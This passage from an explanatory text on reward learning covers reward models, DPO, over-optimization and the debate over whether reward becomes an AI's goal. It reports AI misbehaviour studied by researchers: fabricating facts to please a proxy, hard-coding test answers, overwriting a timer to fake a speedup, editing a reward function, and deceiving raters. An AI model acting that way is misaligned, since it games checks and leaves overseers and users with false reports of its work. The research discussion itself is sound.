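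A robot that takes every action as the person's best attempt at the task would draw the wrong conclusion from a demonstration designed to teach. In a navigation test with 500 random reward functions, the robot learned a more accurate reward function from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones. The expert tends to go straight to the best spot and stay there, so the robot learns little about other places.

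The first method for solving these games was practical only for very small problems. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person act rationally. In their larger problems, the person's best strategy still included teaching.

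### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Trainers of language models usually collect a simpler kind of evidence. The model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. The trainer's reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

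Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way.

Suppose three raters in four choose A. The average loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, about 1.1, because the formula then predicts 0.75. The gap between scores therefore reflects how consistently raters choose A. It measures how much better they think A is only if they choose A more consistently the better they think it is. If every rater found A very slightly better and chose it, widening the gap would always lower the average loss, however large the gap became.

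Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction or the loss, because the scores become 102 and 101 and the difference is still 1. Adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change them either, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. This does little harm when the policy is choosing among answers to a single prompt, since the constant shifts all their scores equally. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant.

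### The reward implied by a policy

Direct preference optimization takes advantage of this freedom to do without a reward model. Trainers normally maximize the score minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the policy that results:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) the new one. Taking logarithms gives the reward that would have produced a given policy:

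r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the trainer can replace the score with the first term and adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' choices.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the original model gave answers A and B a probability of 0.1 each. Training raises A's probability to 0.2 and lowers B's to 0.05. The implied rewards are log 2 and −log 2, or about 0.69 and −0.69, and the implied probability that a rater prefers A is 0.8.

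This implied reward restates how far training raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Any policy that gives every answer some probability has an implied reward relative to any other such policy, however it was produced, so the existence of one is no reason to think that the language model consults or pursues it.

### What the scores track

A fitted reward model predicts which answers raters pick. Trainers hope it also tracks what is good for users, but this requires a further assumption, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the belief that the judgments of paid labellers in a controlled setting match what later users want. A rater who can't check a fact may well prefer an answer that is confident but wrong, and a model that learns this preference has still fitted its data correctly.

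It is also unclear what raters judge when they compare clips of multi-step behaviour. Researchers usually assume that they compare the sum of rewards in each clip, called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people respond instead to how far each clip departs from optimal behaviour.

Suppose a van loses 1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Two clips both start five steps away. In one, the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts that raters will be evenly split. The alternative measure, regret, also takes account of where a clip starts and ends:

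regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

V* is the value of a state under an optimal policy. The good clip ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad clip ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a regret difference of 4, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a rater prefers the good clip.

The two models can even rank two clips in opposite orders. In another of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another has just escaped a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has touched the wall, but the other model ranks the second clip higher.

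Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who judged how a delivery van moved on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Subjects learned these amounts in dollars, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained.

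| Model of the subjects' choices | Average loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Even chance for each clip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's choices better than the partial-return model, but neither predicts them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the subject's actual choice a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for partial return. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the sample was small, at about 18 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that part it did worse than driving at random.

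The regret model assumes that raters can recognize good behaviour, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder. It is also more difficult to use, because computing regret requires the optimal values for a reward function that changes during learning.

### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that the network learns approximately the optimal advantage, rather than a reward, if raters judge by regret and the trainer fits their choices with the partial-return formula. The optimal advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the best action available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others.

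For the coffee robot with the coffee in C, moving right has an optimal advantage of 0 in both A and B, while moving left has an advantage of −0.09 in A and −0.19 in B. A trainer who used these numbers as rewards would quickly get the right behaviour, because the robot could tell from each number alone whether the action was good. Knox and colleagues think this explains why the usual method works so well despite its poor model of how people judge.

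The trouble comes from the arbitrary constant, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine. Adding 0.2 to every number would again make wandering better than fetching the coffee, because a trip from B to A and back would earn 0.21 instead of losing 0.19. A robot that used the same numbers correctly, by taking the highest-scoring action in each cell, would still go right.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 runs on small grids, and performance differed in 75 of them. They had predicted that a robot using the scores as rewards would never finish if some loop had a positive total, and would head for an ending if every loop had a negative total. Their prediction was right about which use would do better in 73 of the 75 runs. Including clips that continue after the episode has ended, with nothing more to gain or lose, brings the constant closer to the right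 value but doesn't fully correct it.

They think the developers of chat assistants may have been learning advantages. Developers collect comparisons of single replies and then train the policy as if later turns in the conversation didn't matter. Ignoring later turns would be odd if the learned score were a reward, but an advantage already accounts for what comes later. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption, so the method's success doesn't show which is right.

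The choice still affects what would make the scores wrong. If the coffee moved from C, a reward for reaching the coffee would still be correct, but an advantage function learned before the move would be wrong because it would still give the highest score to going right.

### What happens when a policy optimizes the score

A reward model can predict choices well on ordinary answers and fail on the unusual answers that training makes common. The table adapts a three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A good answer has a true quality of 0.9, a mediocre one 0.6 and a bad one 0.4. The original model gives the bad answer 2% of the time and each of the other two 49% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the bad answer has this feature, so the good answer scores 0.54, the mediocre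 one 0.36 and the bad one 0.64.

| Penalty λ for leaving the original model | Share of bad answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Stronger optimization raises the score further but makes the answers much worse. On a constitutive reading, where the score defines what people want, the most strongly optimized policy would still be the best.

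Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as over-optimization, in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human opinion and trained proxy reward models on its judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell. According to Bista, this happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Lambert describes a related test, also from 2022, in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other. Direct preference optimization has the same weakness.

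More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support adds nothing and risks over-optimization. They derived the law from a simplified model and then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

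Updating the proxy during training may not be enough to prevent over-optimization. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update realigned a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, but the policy over-optimized it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust.

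The most detailed recent measurements come from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama language models against a proxy from each family, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off rather than collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty for divergence. It began to fall in a run with a looser penalty.

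The policies' behaviour after training depended on the errors in the proxy. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before this training. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Neither proxy distinguished correct answers from wrong ones that the user had suggested, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion did not raise the score, and the policies' rate of agreement barely changed.

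Occasional checks against the gold score reduced the damage. For the same expected penalty, frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones. But the gold score in this study, as in Gao's, is the output of reward models. These experiments therefore measure how far a proxy drifts from the source of its labels, but they don't measure any gap between that source and what people want.

### Whether people have preferences to find

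Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the search for a hidden reward function. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when asked, and that these preferences are not always stable or complete. The sum of many people's ratings may not track their welfare, or what any of them would accept as fair.

Tan and colleagues also criticize the model of human error behind these methods. Inverse reward design and the Bradley–Terry formula both assume that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. This allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, such as fearing losses too much or misjudging small probabilities, and more data from the same people will not average these out. Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, such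 as those of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected.

They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. The delivery van task is one example, since everything in it has a price in dollars. A defender of the evidential view could go further and say that ratings may be evidence of something other than preferences. If the right target is the standard of a good assistant, ratings, written rules and demonstrations are all evidence about that standard, and a system can still be uncertain about it and ask questions.

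This reply defends the general idea but not the current formal methods. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that θ is fixed at the start of the game and that the person already knows it, so only the robot has to learn it. If people form their preferences partly in conversation with the assistant, there is no fixed θ to infer, and an assistant could score well by leading them to want whatever is easiest to provide.

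## The view that reward trains the agent without becoming its goal

The previous two views treat a reward function as a statement, definitive or unreliable, of what someone wants. A third view focuses on how the learning algorithm uses reward in training, which is to change the agent's parameters so that some actions become more likely. The trained agent may or may not pursue reward itself.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler briefly described rewards as a source of information and direction for the system that does the training, and denied that they are "sources of value for agents". Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) drew a related distinction between a system that a training process has optimized and a system that is itself optimizing for something. The best-known version is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner says that he believed the opposite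 while writing his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he advises others to check the mathematics.

### What one reward does to a policy

Suppose a robot chooses once between left and right, and the coffee is on the right. Each action has a number h, called its preference, and the policy turns the two preferences into probabilities:

π(right) = exp(h_right) / (exp(h_right) + exp(h_left))

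Both preferences start at 0, so the odds are even. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(a)R(a), where the sum runs over the two actions. The environment fixes R(a), so only the probabilities depend on the preferences, and the gradient of J is:

∇J = Σ R(a)∇π(a) = Σ π(a)R(a)∇log π(a)

The second form is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the algorithm can estimate it from samples without knowing what the untried actions would have earned. After each sampled action it makes this update:

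change in parameters = step size × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. If the robot goes right, the last term is 1 − π(right) when updating the preference for right and −π(left) when updating the preference for left. When both actions are equally likely, these terms are 0.5 and −0.5. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going right rises from 0.50 to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

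The reward enters the update only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have cut it to 0.27. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and after the update it still consists of two preferences, with slightly different values. PPO multiplies by the advantage instead of the raw reward, but the advantage also only scales the update.

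### The red floor

Suppose the robot now has two inputs. The first is 1 when it sees coffee on its right and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the floor is red, which it always is. Each action's preference is a weighted sum of the inputs, and all the weights start at 0.

The robot sees coffee on the right, goes right and receives a reward of 1. The update for each weight is the same as before, multiplied by its input. Both inputs are 1, so both sets of weights change by the same amount. The robot has learned equally strongly to go right when it sees coffee there and to go right on red floors. If someone takes the coffee away, it still goes right with probability 0.73.

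On a second trip the coffee is on the left. The robot happens to go left and again receives a reward of 1. The coffee input is 0 this time, so only the floor weights change.

| What the robot sees | P(right) after the first trip | P(right) after the second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red floor, coffee on the right | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Red floor, no coffee on the right | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The reward was the same on both trips. A trip on which the coffee and the floor called for different actions began to separate the two.

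The same arithmetic applies to a third input, which is 1 when the robot predicts a reward and bases its choice on that prediction. This robot makes no such predictions, so the input is 0 and the update to the weights on that input is also 0. If the input had been 1, the update would have strengthened those weights exactly as much as the weights on the coffee and floor inputs.

In a deep network, training also changes the features that later layers use, and can build new ones. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of all algorithms, and now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He still thinks training can extend concepts a network already has more easily than it can build new ones. For example, someone who has learned to run from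 wolves can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general.

### Turner's argument

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

His main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens whatever led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or the habit of raising a slice that is close to the mouth. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would grow stronger too, and enough repetition could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. But that thought is only one of the things learning could strengthen, and reward does not create it.

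He then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot later works out that the button drives its training. It could seize the button, but pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again. Because training has strengthened the robot's computations about trash, it has no reason to press the button and some reason not to, since a robot that turned itself into a button-presser would stop putting trash away. Turner thinks most people don't seek out the most direct stimulation of their own reward circuits for the same reason. They have come to care about things such as their dogs, which they would neglect if they did.

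Turner admits that describing a network's computations as English thoughts is speculative. He thinks intelligent agents will probably value reward to some degree, as many people do, but he claims that it will not be their primary motive.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of this in terms of selection. In the basic algorithms, the model acts, a separate program scores the recorded episodes, and gradient descent alters the parameters. If the model had a point of view, it would experience only a series of episodes, each begun with a slightly altered mind and no memory of the last. Ringer compares this process to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. People often compare it instead to training a dog with biscuits, where the dog learns to sit because it wants the biscuit.

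The breeding analogy is imperfect too, because gradient descent adjusts one network by small steps and can reach only policies along its path, whereas a breeder picks from a varied population. The original comparison to training a dog with biscuits is also more apt than Ringer allows. The dog's brain doesn't receive the biscuit either, only a signal that changes the connections there, and dogs go on sitting after the biscuits stop.

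Ringer's account clarifies how deception could arise when people rate a model's answers. It describes two mechanisms that differ from the usual explanation, in which the model deceives raters to get more reward. In the first, raters may score deceptive answers highly without noticing the deception, and training then makes such answers more common. In the second, training may produce a model with a goal of its own that correlates with high scores, and the model may deceive people in pursuit of that goal. The first mechanism doesn't require the model to have a goal, so training on bad scores is still risky even if the view is correct.

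Ringer also concludes that a learned goal will obviously not be to get more reward, because the model never sees the reward. This conclusion is too strong, since a model may know about its reward from some other source, and people can pursue things they have only heard of.

### Three claims

Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), where he separates three claims:

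- Reward is not the agent's goal by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

The robot with two preferences establishes the first claim, because an algorithm trained it to earn reward but it has nowhere to store a goal of earning reward. Some agents are reward maximizers by design. AIXI, for example, is an idealized agent that always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, though no computer could run it. Turner accepts this but sees no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

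Few people would dispute the claim in this form, and some readers think Turner exaggerates how many ever disputed it. When a textbook says an agent maximizes reward, it may mean only that the training algorithm searches for policies with high returns. *Reward is enough* can be read the same way, because a reward can drive an agent to develop abilities whether or not the agent comes to pursue it. But the confusion does exist. Turner reports that he challenged the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio at a workshop over slides which, as Turner understood them, presented trained policies as reward maximizers by default. Another reader of his account suspects that the two were talking past each other, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the trained policy pursues.

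Olli Järviniemi reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, later withdrew the review, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still thinks it worth saying that an agent's pursuit of reward is not guaranteed by definition. But he also thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and regrets that his review could have led people to think otherwise.

### Whether reward functions represent goals

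The second claim conflicts more directly with the standard view. Turner's best evidence is reward shaping, in which a trainer rewards steps on the way to the desired behaviour. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs gives it a treat when its front paws first leave the ground. The trainer does this because it helps the dog learn the next step, not because they value paws slightly off the ground.

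In the three-cell coffee example, shaping can change the rewards without changing the best policy. Cell B gets a bonus of 0.5 and the other cells get 0. Each move earns its original reward plus 0.9 times the new cell's bonus, minus the old cell's bonus. Moving from A to B now earns 0.45, and moving from B to the coffee earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return for a direct trip from A is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Every return from B falls by 0.5, so the policies keep the same order there. The new reward function works better for training because the robot receives a useful signal on its first correct move. But anyone who read each reward as a measure of how good the move is would think reaching B is nearly as good as getting the coffee.

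A defender of the standard view can reply that the return represents the goal, and that the shaped and unshaped returns rank policies identically from every cell. Turner's argument doesn't rule out writing a reward function to represent a goal, and the theorem of Bowling and colleagues shows when this is possible. A score of 1 for a win at Go, for example, clearly represents what the designers wanted. The second claim therefore fails as a general rule. It is still true that a reward function can have other uses, and that one that describes a goal well doesn't necessarily train an agent well.

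*Two notions of a goal* (2025) resolves much of this disagreement by distinguishing two things that are both naturally called goals. A success metric is the output of the reward function, and target states are the states that a learned policy leads the agent to pursue. Agents typically acquire target states because training optimizes a success metric. In slides from 2026 on what reward might correspond to in people, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension. Whatever plays the role of reward should be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, but it should also be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. Turner's response amounts to giving up the second requirement.

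### The objection from convergence theorems

The third claim is a prediction, and convergence theorems seem to count against it. These theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest return. If tampering with the reward gives the highest return, those algorithms will eventually learn to tamper.

Suppose a fault in the coffee world gives the robot a reward of 10 each time it pushes left against the wall in A. Pushing forever gives a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, compared with 0.9 for fetching the coffee. If the robot learns with an algorithm that stores action values in a table and keeps trying every action in every cell, it will end up pushing the wall and never fetching coffee. This is the choice a reward optimizer would make, by Turner's definition, although the robot's table contains no concept of reward.

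Turner replies that the theorems require the agent to explore endlessly, which no real agent does. He compares a learner that must try everything to a person whose brain forces them to cross the world for cocaine because it would be extremely rewarding. People can decline to try cocaine, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

If the robot already goes right from A with probability 0.999, it will find the fault about once in a thousand visits. Until then the fault has no effect on it. But a single policy-gradient update after it finds the fault, with a step size of 1 and counting only the immediate reward, would cut the probability of going right to about two in a million. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do, and so concedes that an agent that presses the button early may well learn to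 keep pressing it.

His reply is strongest for robots in the physical world. A program in a simulator can fail millions of times without doing harm, so its designers can let it explore far more. Even so, the theorems' conditions don't literally hold for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no training run will sample more than a tiny fraction of them. The theorems therefore don't show that a trained model will pursue its reward, but this isn't evidence that it won't. Training could still find faults in the reward that the model can exploit by behaving only slightly differently from how it already does.

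Turner also argues that an intelligent agent would avoid the button to protect its current goals, but this depends on how the agent evaluates plans. An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward will press the button, while if it ranks them by a learned value function, as *Reward Function Design* describes for actor-critic agents, the outcome depends on which plans that function has learned to rate highly.

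### The objection from selection

Another objection is that selection for reward happens at several levels. Gradient descent favours policies that score well, researchers keep the algorithms that produce such policies, and developers discard runs with poor scores. After enough selection, one might expect the remaining policies to have scoring well as a goal.

Turner answers that the same inference would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, produced creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things as strongly as it selects for getting reward. The red-floor example shows this, since the weights for coffee and floor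 rose together.

This answer is correct as long as the correlation is perfect, which it rarely is. Suppose a grader makes a mistake on one task in twenty, giving 0 to the intended solution and 1 to something else. An agent that always does the intended task scores 0.95 on average, while an agent that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and does it, scores 1, so selection favours the second. The selection arguments for reward-seeking address how far this pressure goes in practice and whether simpler habits would score equally well.

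Some kinds of selection are too weak to matter much. A developer who trains twelve copies of an agent and keeps the best one supplies at most log₂ 12 (about 3.6) bits of information, which is very little for specifying a motive. Gradient descent supplies far more over a training run, as do researchers who have spent years refining algorithms to score highly in many environments.

The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Selection could not strengthen our ancestors' thoughts about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but training could strengthen thoughts about reward in a learner that already has that concept.

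### When the policy does receive the reward

In 2023 Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn a policy directly without an explicit model of the environment. The writer Gwern, whose objection prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. There is also a counterexample among the policy-gradient methods to which Turner limited the essay.

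In a task with two levers, the left lever usually gives a reward at first. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull it. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. A second network has a memory and receives the rewards from its previous pulls as input. If the experimenter swaps the levers often during training, this network can learn to detect a swap and change levers with its weights frozen.

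Bayes' rule gives the best moment to change levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just been swapped. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds are about 0.65 to 1 after three failures and 2.6 to 1 after four, so the network should change levers after the fourth. REINFORCE can train a network to behave as if it had a model of the environment, even though the algorithm itself has none.

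This refutes any general claim that policy-gradient training cannot produce an agent that tracks reward, but it doesn't settle what the agent pursues. The network receives rewards as inputs through one channel, and the rewards that multiply its updates come through another. The two happened to agree. If someone fed the trained network false reports of success, it would probably follow them. And because pulling the lever that yields reward is the whole task, the agent never has to choose between reward and task completion, the choice on which Turner's definition depends.

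### Specification gaming and pursuing the signal

By 2025 language models were often caught cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his view. He answered in his restatement that "reward hacking", as researchers had used the term since 2016, covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce highly rated work, for example by hard-coding the answers that a set of tests expects. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number, or by searching for the text its reward model scores highest. Turner thinks the observed behaviour was almost purely specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about. He admits that he nearly conceded the point and had drafted a post saying that some of his predictions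 were wrong.

Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to game easier tasks altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence about tampering, and he acknowledges that there were no comparable data on models that choose actions for their reward without tampering. A model's written reasoning is not conclusive either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might want reward, but it might also be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in stories, or seeking reward as a step towards some other aim.

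The boundary between specification gaming and tampering is not always clear. One reply to the restatement describes a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. This looks like tampering, because the model altered the measuring instrument. Another reader suggests tracing the causal chain from the work, through the measurements, to the computed reward and the number the learning algorithm receives. By this account, the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at a robot, so overwriting it is still specification gaming. Tracing the chain makes the classification more consistent, but the timer example shows that a model can interfere with measurement without changing the reward function.

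Others doubt that the distinction matters. One commenter thinks models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and expects this to cause many of the same dangers. Another points out that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply is that the distinction affects what designers need to do. If an agent pursued the signal itself, they would mainly need to protect the machinery that computes it, and would worry less that the agent had learned some unrelated goal. The distinction would also matter more if models kept learning during use, because the signal would still be present.

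### What Turner conceded, and what would prove him wrong

Turner no longer endorses one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models read about reinforcement learning before they undergo it. In the red-floor example, this means the third input can already be 1 when training begins.

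This makes another remark in the 2022 essay more important. Turner noted that when an agent trains on many kinds of task, all of them might strengthen computations about reward, while only mazes strengthen a skill specific to mazes. A language model's training is similarly broad. But any other computation that is useful in every task, such as working out what the user's instructions mean, has the same advantage, so breadth alone doesn't favour computations about reward.

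The restatement gives two more reasons for thinking reward optimization likelier than he had in 2022. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AI systems. He has also come to think that it is easy to give language models priorities in general, and that someone who wanted a reward optimizer could probably get one by asking. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously, and he set out conditions under which he would be wrong. His first prediction fails if a credible published result describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

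- Given a clear choice, it prefers a higher reward signal without completing the task to completing the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- The preference came from standard training. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns rewards.

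The second prediction, about the cause, fails if the first prediction fails and researchers also show that the AI stereotype was not responsible. They could show this by repeating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype first, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

These conditions make the third claim testable, but they are demanding. A model that always followed its grader's known preferences over its user's, without interfering with the grader, would not meet the third condition. It would still be reward-seeking, and OpenAI has tested for this behavior by forcing models to choose between a grader and an opposing authority. The word "deceiving" is also open to dispute. A model that invents a convincing citation to score well with a reward model has deceived the process that assigns its reward, but it has also merely found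 an unintended way to produce a highly rated answer.

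## The view that an agent's goals lie in its learned value function

Turner's argument is mainly about policies that never look up a reward before acting. An agent that plans has to compare its plans, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds that it does so using its learned value function. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he describes a future AI with a world model that predicts what would happen, a value function that scores how desirable that would be, and a planner that uses both. A separate reward function updates the value function after the agent acts. On this view, the agent wants whatever its value function currently scores highly.

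Byrnes's favourite evidence comes from human behaviour. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug. They would find the drug rewarding, but they assign a low value to the plan of taking it and act on that value. Some people who are already addicted take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and so change their future rewards to suit their present values.

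### One planning step

Byrnes sees his imagined AI as an extension of MuZero, a DeepMind program. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 video games without giving it the rules. It plans with three learned functions:

- The representation function turns what the agent observes into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
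- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. It therefore includes the agent's reward predictor.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value, along with a probability for each possible next action. It therefore includes the critic.

To score a plan of two steps, the program adds the predicted rewards to the critic's value for the state at the end:

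score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²v

Suppose the coffee robot plans this way in a corridor too long to search to the end. Going left brings a predicted reward of 0.3 for a biscuit on the first step, then leads to a dead end with a value of 0. Going right brings no predicted reward for two steps but ends in a cell that the critic values at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the left plan scores 0.3 and the right plan scores 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.65, so the robot goes right. The right plan's score comes entirely from the critic. If someone has removed the coffee and the cell is now worthless, the robot still goes right, because the calculation doesn't use the actual reward function. Actual rewards are used only afterwards, as training data.

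MuZero runs 50 such simulations for each decision in video games and 800 in board games. It favours actions that have scored well so far, with a bonus for those that its policy network assigns a high probability and the search has rarely tried.

MuZero's learned value function matters most in board games. The only reward comes at the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues did not train MuZero to predict rewards in these games. When the search in AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, reached a finished game, it used the true result, whereas MuZero's search still uses the value function's prediction.

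Dreamer, another planning agent, uses its critic only during training. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes how Dreamer learns a world model and then trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. The critic forecasts the reward in these sequences, and the policy learns to take actions with high forecasts. Dreamer then acts on the policy without searching. MuZero's policy also learns much of what its search finds. MuZero performed well in video games even when it chose actions with the policy network alone. The goals of such agents lie partly in trained habits, which could persist for a while if the critic changed.

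### How a critic can be wrong about reward

A critic may have too little experience. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's online series on brain-like AI that he revised in 2026, gives the example of an agent that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying. Its history is equally consistent with a value function that gives low scores to lying and one that gives low scores to getting caught. The two would score a lie that nobody will discover differently. A value function that gives high scores to reward itself is consistent with any history.

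The agent can also give credit to the wrong cause. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will be nervous around Jessa. The agent can only credit things it has a concept of, and it has hardly any concepts at the start of training.

A change in the environment makes an agent's old values outdated, as happened when the coffee moved, and a change in the agent's own understanding can do the same. Byrnes compares this second kind of change to what happens when a person who aims to get into heaven loses their faith. An AI that values doing what its user wants may later learn that the user's wishes contradict each other, and it is unclear what its goal would then refer to.

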